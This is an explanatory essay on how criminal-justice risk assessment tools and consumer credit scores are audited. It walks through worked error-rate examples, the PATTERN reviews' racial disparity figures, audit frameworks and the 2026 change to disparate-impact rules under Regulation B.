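# Auditing risk assessment tools in criminal justice and consumer lending against moral and legal values

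## What risk assessment tools do and what an audit is

A risk assessment tool is a rule or model that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event, such as rearrest, a missed court date or a default on a loan. Judges see these scores when they decide whom to release before trial. Prison staff use them to set security levels and prepare parole decisions, and lenders use them to accept or refuse applications and to price loans. According to *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the news site The Appeal, American criminal justice has had risk assessments since at least the 1930s, though for decades they relied on the judgment of a psychologist or probation officer.

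*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concluded that most criminal justice tools in use today rely on classical statistical methods, in some cases just a weighted sum of a few facts. It found only one real deployment of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

The institutions behind these tools make claims about them. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the foundation's bail tool does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography. *Solutions*, a sales page from the vendor Equivant, describes its COMPAS tool as nationally validated. Michigan's prison department announced that on December 1, 2026, it would start a trial of a classification system that it expects to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*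 (Cartwright, 2026) notes that the announcement does not explain how the department calculated that figure. An audit tests whether such claims hold, starting from how the tool produces a score.

### From recorded facts to a decision

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting and book him into a county jail. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), so a member of staff looks up nine facts about his age, current charge and record before he sees a judge. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the tool's users, restricts staff to official adult records, so they may not use his juvenile history or anything he tells them in an interview. Unless he missed a hearing because he was in jail, it counts if the court responded with a warrant or similar order, even if the court later dismissed the case.

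His record contains an open theft charge, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each fact, so anyone can work out his scores by hand.

| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence not violent | – | – | 0 |
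| Earlier charge still pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

Higher scores mean higher risk. The pending charge, an accusation no court has ruled on yet, counts most toward his new-arrest score. Age also affects the score. If police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have had 5 points and a score of 4.

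To turn scores into suggested conditions of release, each jurisdiction must first write a local policy that pairs the two. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this policy a Release Conditions Matrix. One county might pair this man's scores with a reminder call before each hearing, and its neighbour might require weekly visits to an officer. A threshold is a point on the scale where the treatment changes. The judge weighs the scores and suggested conditions with everything else in the case, and may depart from them.

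Lenders assess loan applications in a similar way, often with less human judgment. Suppose a woman asks for $12,000 to buy a car. The lender obtains her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from banks and card issuers. The file shows one payment 30 days late, card balances at 70 percent of their limits, and no account older than four years. A scoring model converts these facts into a number, commonly between 300 and 850. Unlike on the PSA, a higher number means a lower risk. Her score is 640. In the lender's past data, 8 of every 100 borrowers with scores near 640 fell at least 90 days behind within two years. The lender accepts no more than 5 in 100 on its standard terms, which puts its threshold at 680. It therefore refuses her or offers her a more expensive loan, perhaps without any employee having read her file.

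The bail tool and the loan model both have inputs, weights, a score, a threshold, and a rule that attaches a consequence to each side of the threshold. Both are also built around an outcome label, the recorded event that the developers chose to predict. The lender's label is a payment 90 days late, and the label for the PSA's new-arrest scale is any arrest during pretrial release, including one by citation or summons.

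### The main tools

COMPAS is a commercial product that Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed in the late 1990s to plan and manage the cases of people under correctional supervision (*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It now produces scores for general reoffending, violent reoffending, noncompliance and failure to appear. Wisconsin is among the states that have adopted it, and judges there may consider its scores at sentencing. However, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' training slides, titled *COMPAS*, list "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not.

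The PSA is in use across Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* also lists many individual counties, including Los Angeles County and the counties around Chicago and Houston.

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN. It combines 15 facts about a person, 11 of which can change during a sentence, and sorts people into four risk levels, with separate models for women and men. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), eligible prisoners earn credits toward early transfer out of prison, but those at medium or high risk must petition the warden to have the credits applied.

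Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used the risk assessment tool RisCanvi since 2009. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), it uses 43 factors to classify people as low, medium or high risk, and staff use the result when they advise on parole, sentence conditions and rehabilitation programmes.

Credit scores estimate the chance that a borrower will be seriously late on payments. Lenders use them for credit cards, car loans and mortgages. The best-known American brands are FICO and VantageScore.

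### Measuring the errors

Calling a tool accurate can mean several things. In an invented example, a county scores 1,000 people from 1 to 5, releases all of them so that every outcome can be observed, and records who is rearrested within a year.

| Score | Predicted chance of rearrest | People | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 320 | 16 | 304 |
| 2 | 10% | 240 | 24 | 216 |
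| 3 | 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 40% | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| 5 | 60% | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| All | | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the event occurs, here 200 of 1,000, or 20 percent. Suppose the county sets its threshold at 4, so that it flags the 240 people who score 4 or 5 as high risk.

- The false positive rate is the share flagged among people for whom the event does not occur. The county flagged 120 of those 800, which is 15 percent.
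- The false negative rate is the share not flagged among people for whom the event does occur. The county missed 80 of those 200, which is 40 percent.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the event occurs: 120 of 240, or 50 percent.
- Calibration means that a given score goes with the same observed frequency of the event, in each group if one checks by group. In the table the observed frequencies match the predictions exactly. Of the 120 people with a predicted chance of 40 percent, for example, 48 were rearrested.

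The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because the same 120 people appear in both calculations. They are 15 percent of the people who stayed out of trouble and half of the people the county flagged.

If the county raises the threshold to 5, the false positive rate drops to 6 percent and the positive predictive value rises to 60 percent, but the false negative rate rises from 40 to 64 percent. The scores and their calibration do not change. Where to set the threshold depends on how much worse it is to detain someone needlessly than to release someone who offends, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat it as a normative choice that cannot be settled with data.

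Accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right, is a poor guide here. With the threshold at 4, the county's predictions are correct for 800 of 1,000 people. They would also be correct for 800 if the county predicted, without the tool, that nobody would be rearrested. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect ranking. The invented tool's AUC is 0.79, higher than the 0.64 to 0.73 that a systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. Michigan's 30 percent could refer to any of these measures or to none.

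Confusing the false positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are wrong can mislead readers about a tool's errors. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reported an "82% false-positive rate" for RisCanvi because more than four in five of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. The same article gives the tool's specificity, the share of non-reoffenders it rated low risk, as 57 percent, which makes the false positive rate 43 percent. The 82 percent is the share of flagged people who did not reoffend, so the positive predictive value was 18 percent. The 82 and 43 percent figures are both correct if about one inmate in nine reoffended, because when an event is rare, even a moderate false positive rate produces more false positives than true positives.

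Base rates also depend on how a study defines the outcome. About 45 percent of people leaving US federal prisons are rearrested or return to custody within three years, according to GAO. Singh and Castillo found a rate of 39 percent in Catalonia, but they counted only people who returned to prison to serve a new sentence, over five years, so the two numbers do not show which system has more reoffending. A label such as "high risk" does not carry a fixed probability either. Fewer than 20 percent of people in the top risk group of the federal courts' pretrial tool face a new charge while on release, according to The Appeal, so a judge who reads the highest of the five levels as near certainty will greatly overestimate the risk.

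### What makes a check an audit

An audit is a structured check of a system's design, behaviour or effects against a stated criterion, with the results reported to someone who can act on them. A criterion is a precise condition that the system either meets or fails. For example, the Bureau of Prisons must first assess a new arrival's risk within 28 days. GAO used this deadline as one criterion, checked the bureau's records against it, and told Congress that the bureau had met it for about 75 percent of arrivals.

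Validation is narrower than an audit and tests whether the score predicts the outcome label. For example, *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), by the research firm PRA, compared PSA scores with outcomes in a sample of 4,570 cases from one South Dakota county. A good result may not hold for another use or place. Partnership on AI's *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools* warns that a tool may predict arrests accurately before trial but poorly after conviction, or accurately in one jurisdiction but poorly in another.

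A tool can also pass validation while violating a value that its owner has declared. Suppose a prison service has promised that progress in rehabilitation will count in a prisoner's favour. Its staff offer a training course first to the people with the longest criminal records. Of the 400 who complete it, 200 return to prison after release, compared with 180 of the 600 others. If the model's inputs don't include a good measure of criminal record, it will associate completing the course with a higher risk, 50 percent against 30. Those predictions are perfectly calibrated, but finishing the course raises a prisoner's risk score even if it helped him, contrary to the service's promise.

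If an auditor turned the promise into the criterion that completing a course must never raise a score, they could find the fault by checking the sign of a single weight. Singh and Castillo imposed this kind of condition when they built possible replacements for RisCanvi. They constrained the weights so that adverse facts could only raise a score and a good response to rehabilitation could only lower it.

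An impact assessment is done earlier, ideally before anyone adopts the tool, to work out what the tool might do and to whom. Carlos Castillo, who has studied RisCanvi for years, told AlgorithmWatch that nobody had ever done one for RisCanvi. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published worked examples of this kind of reasoning in Roberts's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), including one on AI tools for classifying prisoners.

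Monitoring means checking, for as long as the tool is in use, that it still works as intended. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires users to keep checking that staff score the PSA accurately and report it correctly. Monitoring can also catch failures that have nothing to do with the model. The Catalan newspaper Ara reported in *A study warns that 80% of prisoners...* (2025) that, of 7,302 Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or it had expired after six months.

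### Who audits, and with what access

In an internal audit, the owner's staff or contractors check the tool. A bank's compliance department, for example, might test a new scoring model for discrimination before launch. Internal auditors can see the weights, the training data and the individual files, which is more access than most outsiders get. However, the owner usually chooses the criterion and decides whether anyone else reads the result.

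Outside auditors can work with the cooperation of the tool's owner. GAO had the Bureau of Prisons' individual-level data and interviewed its officials. In Catalonia, the Justice Department's repository holds *Informe Tiresias*, an audit of RisCanvi. Independence makes such findings more credible, but the auditors still depend on the owner for data, so the owner can limit what they examine.

Others audit without any cooperation. The best-known case is *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighs its inputs, so outsiders could assess the tool for bias only through its results, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* observes. Such auditors choose their own criterion and can publish without permission. They can compare scores with later arrests and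 find a gap between groups, but without the weights they will struggle to show which part of the tool produced it.

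## Turning a stated value into a test

To test a value such as equal treatment, an auditor first has to turn it into a condition that records could confirm or contradict. That takes several steps, and each can lose part of what the institution promised. Suppose a county says that its bail tool treats defendants equally regardless of race.

| Step | In the county's case | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
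| Value | Equal treatment regardless of race | – |
| Claim | The tool does not overstate the risk of Black defendants | What police and judges do before and after the score |
| Criterion | Black and white defendants with the same score are equally likely to offend on release | Other meanings of equal treatment, such as equal rates of needless detention |
| Measure | The gap in arrest rates at each score | Offences without an arrest, and arrests without an offence |
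| Tolerance | A gap of at most 3 percentage points | A reason for choosing 3 over 1 or 10 |
| Evidence | Two years of court records | People who stayed in jail, and groups too small to measure |

A tolerance can be tested only with a sample large enough to measure gaps that small. Suppose 200 Black and 200 white defendants have a score of 4, and the true arrest rate is 40 percent in both groups. Chance alone would often produce an observed gap of several points, and in 1 sample out of 20 the gap would exceed about 10 points. With so few people, the county could not show that it keeps the gap within 3 points. It would need roughly 2,000 defendants from each group at that score.

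*Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, examines how concepts are turned into measures. Jacobs and Wallach use the social scientists' term "construct" for things like risk or creditworthiness, which people can't observe and have to infer from things they can. A measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to measure. Among other checks, Jacobs and Wallach ask whether a measure covers the whole concept, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and what happens when people start using it. A scale labelled "danger to the public" that predicts any arrest, including for shoplifting, could predict arrests very well and still fail the first check. They also treat fairness as a contested construct, so people who argue over fairness statistics may actually disagree about what fairness means.

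### Ethics-based audits and criterion audits

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Jakob Mökander and colleagues, 2021) describes one approach. An ethics-based audit is a structured process that checks whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms, including ones that no law imposes. An auditor might ask a prison service how it reconciles a promise of rehabilitation with a score that mostly reflects old convictions, and who approved its use. The result may be a list of tensions for the service to debate. This suits the early steps, when people have yet to agree on what the value means. But it gives outsiders less basis for holding the service to account, because two competent auditors could reach different views without either showing that the service had failed.

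Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, start from an existing law or standard. In their "criterion audit", an independent outside auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of that law or standard. Each criterion must be verifiable or observable and precise enough for the auditor to give an unambiguous opinion, and the system must satisfy every criterion. The company submits documents, and the auditor checks them, for instance by watching staff rerun a calculation. The auditor then publishes a finding on each criterion and an overall result.

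For example, they wrote 14 criteria for New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools. Eight concern the statistics on disparities between groups. The other six require evidence that the company has assessed the risk of bias and made someone responsible for it. The law requires only the statistics, and a tool does not have to pass the audit. An employer complies if an auditor has examined the tool within the past year and a summary of the audit is public.

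All the authors work for BABL AI, a firm that sells these audits, but they are frank about the weaknesses. Companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. Flaws in the underlying law also weaken the audit, because a vague requirement is too easy to pass and an overly narrow one turns the audit into a checklist.

### "Unwarranted" disparities in PATTERN

The First Step Act of 2018, which led to the federal prison tool PATTERN, leaves much for the people who test the tool to decide. According to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 3631*, the attorney general's review must evaluate "rates of recidivism among similarly classified prisoners" to identify "unwarranted disparities", including those between demographic groups. Updates to the system must ensure that any such disparities are "reduced to the greatest extent possible".

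This wording favours comparing reoffending rates across groups for people in the same class, which is close to checking calibration by group. It does not cover whether people who do not reoffend are equally likely across groups to be classed as high-risk. But "similarly classified" could mean the same score or the same risk level, and the passage gives no test for when a disparity is warranted.

The Justice Department's research agency hired two consultants to work this out. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) compared the AUC across five racial and ethnic groups, along with the error rates at the line between low and medium risk. Its main test, differential prediction, comes from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing. The consultants fitted a statistical model that predicts recidivism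 from the PATTERN score alone, then added race. If a score means the same for everyone, race should add nothing. If Black men reoffend less often than white men with the same score, the tool overpredicts their risk relative to white men. (Two consecutive sentences in the review's explanation of this test have "overprediction" and "underprediction" the wrong way round.)

The latest published figures are in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. PATTERN has a general tool and a violent tool for each sex. The table shows the general tools, which define recidivism as a new arrest (except for minor traffic offences) or a return to federal custody within three years. The last column shows how far each group's recidivism rate differs, on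 average, from that of white people of the same sex with the same score, in percentage points. A minus sign means overprediction.

| Group | Recidivism rate | Medium or high risk | Positive predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate | Difference at same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43% | 38% | 72% | 19% | 37% | – |
| Black men | 50% | 59% | 66% | 41% | 23% | −6.6 |
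| Hispanic men | 42% | 39% | 66% | 23% | 39% | −4.3 |
| Asian men | 28% | 26% | 67% | 12% | 37% | −9.3 |
| Native American men | 72% | 65% | 83% | 41% | 25% | +12.5 |
| White women | 34% | 20% | 63% | 11% | 64% | – |
| Black women | 27% | 21% | 54% | 13% | 57% | −7.9 |
| Hispanic women | 28% | 15% | 57% | 9% | 69% | −4.4 |
| Asian women | 17% | 11% | 91% | 1% | 38% | −9.9 |
| Native American women | 55% | 25% | 80% | 11% | 64% | +11.1 |

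Black women had a lower recidivism rate than white women, yet a slightly larger share of them were classified as medium or high risk. The women's tool missed 64 percent of those who reoffended, compared with 30 percent for the men's tool, but it had a lower false positive rate, 11 percent compared with 29 percent. The violent tool showed the opposite pattern for Black men, who were about 5 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to face a new arrest for violence.

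The gap for Black men on the general tool has grown. It was under half a point and not statistically significant among men released in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, then 2.1 points for 2016 releases, 3.0 for 2017 and 6.6 for 2019. The consultants mention changing arrest rates as a possible influence but have not established the cause.

An average can also understate the gap at a cutoff that affects how people are treated. People below the cutoff between low and medium risk can earn five extra days of credit toward early transfer for every 30 days of programmes. Among women released in 2014 and 2015, the average gap in recidivism between Black and white women with the same score was 5.8 percentage points. At the cutoff, the gap was about 10 points, with estimated recidivism of 44 percent for Black women and 54 percent for white women.

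The department has changed PATTERN several times. After public comment but before launch, it dropped two items that people believed worsened racial disparities: age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily. The consultants then found coding errors in the development data, and correcting them changed 37 of 60 possible item weights. The corrected version came into use in April 2022 and neither worsened nor solved the differential prediction.

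That same month the attorney general changed the cut-offs on the general tools. A woman now becomes medium risk at 39 points, up from 35. The National Institute of Justice says the new cut-offs reduced the tool's racial impact, and the error rates are consistent with that. The false positive rate fell from 50 percent for Black men released in 2017 to 41 percent for those released in 2019, and from 24 to 19 percent for white men, although some of the drop may come from differences between the people released in those two years. But changing a cut-off does not change anyone's score, so it could not close the gap between people with the same score.

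Closing that gap is difficult with five groups. For men released in 2014 and 2015, the National Institute of Justice calculated that equal predictions would require subtracting 1.4 points from Black men's scores, 3.4 from Hispanic men's and 13.5 from Asian men's, and adding 15.2 to Native American men's. These changes would build race into the score, which raises constitutional questions. The consultants also tried adjusting the weights of individual items, but found this unworkable when the tool overpredicts for some groups and underpredicts for others. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began work with the University of California, Berkeley, on an outcome that counts new convictions instead of arrests, but the 2024 review gives no date for it.

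The weakest step is setting the tolerance, because neither review specifies a gap at which PATTERN would fail. Both report statistical significance, which depends heavily on group size, so the 4.3-point gap for 7,514 Hispanic men is significant while the 9.9-point gap for 96 Asian women is not. The testing standards call for follow-up studies when groups differ, but do not require anyone to discard the test. The agency could therefore call differential prediction its leading concern about PATTERN while the prisons kept using it. The reviews present their figures openly, but they are not criterion audits in Lam's sense, because the department that owns the tool commissioned them and they set no standard for passing or failing.

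The consultants tested PATTERN's formula but not how staff apply it. PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so they calculated scores after the fact for people who had left prison earlier. When researchers checked the scores of people in custody in November 2020, the risk level that staff had recorded by hand differed from the computer's in more than 20 percent of cases. The Federal Bureau of Prisons has since automated the scoring. The next review was to cover the first people with real PATTERN scores. The Act requires a review every year, but in January 2026 the bureau's *AG Reports on FSA* page, which lists the official reports, had nothing on PATTERN later than August 2024.

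### Reading a value off a threshold

The attorney general, who moved PATTERN's cut-offs, at least answers to the president. In many tools, the developer sets the cut-offs. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, Eaglin (2017) argued that the developers of sentencing tools make moral and political choices with little guidance from law. They decide which data to collect, what counts as recidivism and which facts to include, and they have an incentive to prefer data that are cheap and easy to get. Developers or agencies then divide the results into categories, and so decide how much risk is too much. Eaglin wanted the public to have a say in these decisions, which is hard when nobody has written down the value behind a threshold. Simple algebra can sometimes recover that value.

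Suppose a judge can either detain or release a defendant whose chance of offending is p. Let D be the cost of detaining someone who would not have offended, and R the cost of releasing someone who does. Assume that detention prevents the offence and that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of detention is then (1 − p) × D, and the expected cost of release is p × R. Detention is the cheaper option once p exceeds the threshold t at which the two are equal:

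(1 − t) × D = t × R, so t = D / (D + R)

Rearranging the formula gives R / D = (1 − t) / t. A county that detains everyone with a risk above 25 percent is acting as if a wrongful release were three times as bad as a wrongful detention. At 50 percent, the two errors count the same. When a tool has only a few scores, the threshold, and therefore the ratio, can be known only within a range. The invented county in the previous section flagged people with a predicted risk of 40 percent but not those with 20 percent. If it detained everyone it flagged, it would be treating a wrongful release as between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a wrongful detention.

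The formula also works for loans. A lender that refuses anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of default is acting as if a bad loan cost 19 times what a good one earns. The formula's assumptions fit better here, since refusing a loan does prevent the default. But the ratio is based on the lender's own costs, and it leaves out the harm to a reliable borrower who can't buy a car, unless the lender chooses to include that harm.

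For detention the assumptions are shakier, and the answer moves a good deal when they fail:

- If detention prevents only half of the offences, perhaps because some people offend after they get out, a 25 percent threshold implies a ratio of 6 to 1.
- If detention costs the same whatever the person would have done, because he loses his job and the county pays for the cell either way, the ratio is 4 to 1.
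- If the tool overpredicts, and people with a stated risk of 25 percent really have a risk of 15 percent, the ratio is about 5.7 to 1.

If a tool overpredicts risk for only one group, a single threshold applies a different exchange rate to each group. At PATTERN's old cut-off for women, the formula gives 0.85 for white women and 1.27 for Black women. Neither number means much by itself, because withholding credits hardly prevents offences in the way the formula assumes. But if the credits affect both groups alike, the difference means that Black women faced the stricter standard.

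The threshold may also not reflect any judgment about the relative harm of the two kinds of error. A county with 200 jail beds might detain the 200 people with the highest scores. The ratio then describes what the policy does, whether or not anyone ever believed it was right. It is still worth showing to the officials in charge, because if they reject 3 to 1, they have to say what ratio they would accept, and an auditor can use their answer as a criterion.

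Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight developed a more general version of this idea in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022). A policy may put one person ahead of another because that person gains more or because the policy gives that person's welfare more weight. The method estimates how much each household gains, then works out which welfare weights would justify the actual allocation. They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that gave priority to indigenous households. Those households benefited so much more from it than others that the allocation implied a lower weight on their welfare, even though the programme gave them priority. To do the same for bail, an auditor would need to know how detention affects different kinds of defendants, which a risk score does not show.

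### Meeting a standard without giving assurance

Institutions can try to prevent loose testing by adopting a written standard for audits, but a study of forensic DNA software shows how this can fail. When a crime scene sample contains several people's DNA, probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly the sample supports the claim that a suspect contributed to it. A 2020 American standard, ASB 018, sets out how a laboratory should test the software before using it on cases. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared the standard with five laboratory audits of one such program, STRmix. They found that all five audits could count as compliant on a permissive reading, but none achieved the standard's purpose.

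ASB 018 is supposed to cover the whole process, including the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a sample. Two of the audits gave the software the true number instead, which left out any errors by the analyst. In a New York audit that used real estimates, analysts undercounted the contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The Maryland State Police reported false negative rates of up to 16 percent and concluded that the software performed "as expected", but had not defined acceptable performance. No audit used the failures it found to list the kinds of sample that the software should not analyse, although the main purpose was to set such limits.

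Jin and colleagues attribute much of this to the standard's wording. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong count, and a laboratory can do either with very little testing. The standard mentions "predetermined specifications" in a definition but never requires anyone to write them.

Three of the audits predate ASB 018 and only Maryland claims that its audit complies with it, so the study shows more about what the standard would permit than about how laboratories have exploited it. Five reports are also a small sample when 91 American laboratories use STRmix, and two of the researchers regularly testify as experts in cases that involve such software. Still, compliance with the standard can give false comfort. In *United States v. Anderson*, a federal court counted the software's compliance with this and other standards in favour of admitting its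 results. Clear limits can instead lead courts to exclude results. Two other federal courts did so because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated.

A risk tool could pass an equally loose audit. If a rule requires a lender to "consider" disparities, or a prison to look for "unwarranted" ones, whoever runs the test can wait until they see the results to decide how large a disparity to accept.

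### When the goal itself is wrong

Some critics think that most audits start too late, and better wording would not satisfy them. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. They cite an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, which used predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. With a closer measure of need, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those selected, rather than 17.7 percent.

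An audit that only compared predicted with actual costs could have passed this algorithm. Researchers exposed the problem through a different audit, which compared the scores with how ill the patients were. They took this criterion from the programme's purpose, which was to help the sick, rather than from the label the developers had picked. The example therefore counts against audits that accept the outcome label as given, as most validation studies do. An audit that starts from the stated value can catch this kind of error.

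An audit can't settle whether the value it tests is right. Some people think that no prisoner's release date should depend on a forecast, and no error rate would resolve their objection. Ragnedda and Ruiu worry about "bias laundering", in which a political choice is turned into a technical target and then presented to the public with an audit's authority. They want every audit to state who defined the problem and what the alternatives were, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and how people can contest a decision. An auditor can report all of this without judging the policy, and doing so would make it harder to present a narrow result as a broad one.

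Waiting until everyone agrees on the goal also has a drawback, because people in federal prison are earning or losing days under PATTERN now, whatever one thinks of forecasting as a basis for release. Black women can use the finding that PATTERN overpredicts their recidivism by almost 8 points to make an argument under the First Step Act as Congress wrote it.

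## What discrimination law asks an auditor to prove

Discrimination law gives an auditor a stated value that legislators and judges have already partly turned into a test. American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks sufficient justification. To establish disparate treatment, the auditor must show why a lender acted as it did. Motive doesn't matter for disparate impact, so the auditor measures the effect and asks whether the lender had a good enough reason for the practice.

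Suppose a lender never sees its applicants' race, but its model deducts points for living in certain postcodes. Black people make up 80 percent of borrowers there and 20 percent elsewhere, and all other borrowers are white. If the lender chose the postcodes to keep Black applicants out, that is disparate treatment, even though the model doesn't use race. If it chose them because borrowers there default more often, only a disparate impact claim is left, even if the lender knew about the racial effect. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction between knowledge and intent in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, when it asked whether officials had acted "because of" the harm to a group or merely "in spite of" it.

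The code would be identical in both cases, so the auditor needs design documents, staff messages and a record of the variables that the developers tried and dropped. Past loans can also provide a clue. Suppose 8 percent of borrowers in the marked postcodes defaulted, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. The auditor splits the figures by race and finds that 9 percent of Black borrowers and 4 percent of white borrowers defaulted, wherever they lived. The postcode predicts default only because it stands in for race and for whatever is associated with race in these data, such as lower incomes or more expensive loans. This doesn't prove intent, because a developer who never looked at race would have found the same difference between postcodes. The evidence of intent would be much stronger if the developers had seen the split by race and kept the postcode anyway.

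### The steps of an impact claim

The test for disparate impact comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded many Black workers and had no proven connection to the jobs. In a lending case under the framework that grew out of *Griggs*, the person suing first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The lender then has to justify the practice by a legitimate business need. If the lender succeeds, the person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice or model that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

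Auditors often measure the disparity with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. If a lender approves 45 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75. In 1978, federal employment agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. Analysts also apply it to lending, though the federal credit statute doesn't contain it.

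A ratio of 0.75 may be due to chance. With 20 applicants in each group, it means 9 approvals against 12, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4 times in 10 even if both groups had the same prospects. With 2,000 in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation. For the same gap in approval rates, the ratio is also higher when a lender approves most people. If the approval rates were 80 and 95 percent, the gap would still be 15 points and the ratio would be 0.84, above the usual threshold, but the lender would refuse Black applicants four times as often as white ones. Since the ratio covers only people who applied, a lender could also raise it by discouraging weaker Black applicants from applying.

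The ratio also doesn't identify a cause. The groups may differ in income or debt, or another part of the model may be responsible. To measure the postcode's effect, the auditor can rerun the same applications without it. Suppose the approval rates then become 50 and 59 percent, for a ratio of 0.85. The postcode accounts for 6 points of the original 15-point gap, and the auditor still has to explain the other 9. Even a ratio of 1 wouldn't clear the lender, which might be charging one group higher interest.

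At the justification step, the lender would point to the default rates of 8 and 5 percent. Splitting the data by race undermines that defence, because the postcode predicts nothing among people of the same race. But suppose the postcode did carry some real information, and dropping it would raise the share of approved loans that default from 4.0 to 4.1 percent. The question would then be whether the model without it is an acceptable alternative. Under the federal commentary that applied until 2026, the test was whether the lender's need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Auditors can now search by computer for models that come close to this standard, but the commentary, as with PATTERN, gave no figure for how close is close enough.

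### The 2026 credit rule

For almost 50 years, federal regulators applied this framework to all kinds of consumer credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. From 1977 the Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which implements the Act, referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011.

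In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later the CFPB issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule under which the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule has been in force since July 21, 2026. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

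The bureau's main argument is about wording. The Supreme Court has allowed impact claims under statutes that refer to the results of an action. The law against age discrimination in employment, for example, covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other grounds, words the bureau concluded do not refer to effects.

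The bureau has more difficulty with the section of the Fair Housing Act that bars discrimination in home loans. That section has no phrase about results either, but the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that it allows impact claims. The bureau replies that the section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only deliberate discrimination were unlawful. However, the bureau concedes in a footnote to the rule that Congress added the exemption well after it passed the section.

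Opponents also pointed to the credit statute's provision on punitive damages, which depend partly on how far a violation was "intentional". They argued that Congress would have had no reason to include this factor if every violation had to be intentional. The bureau thinks the factor could distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct.

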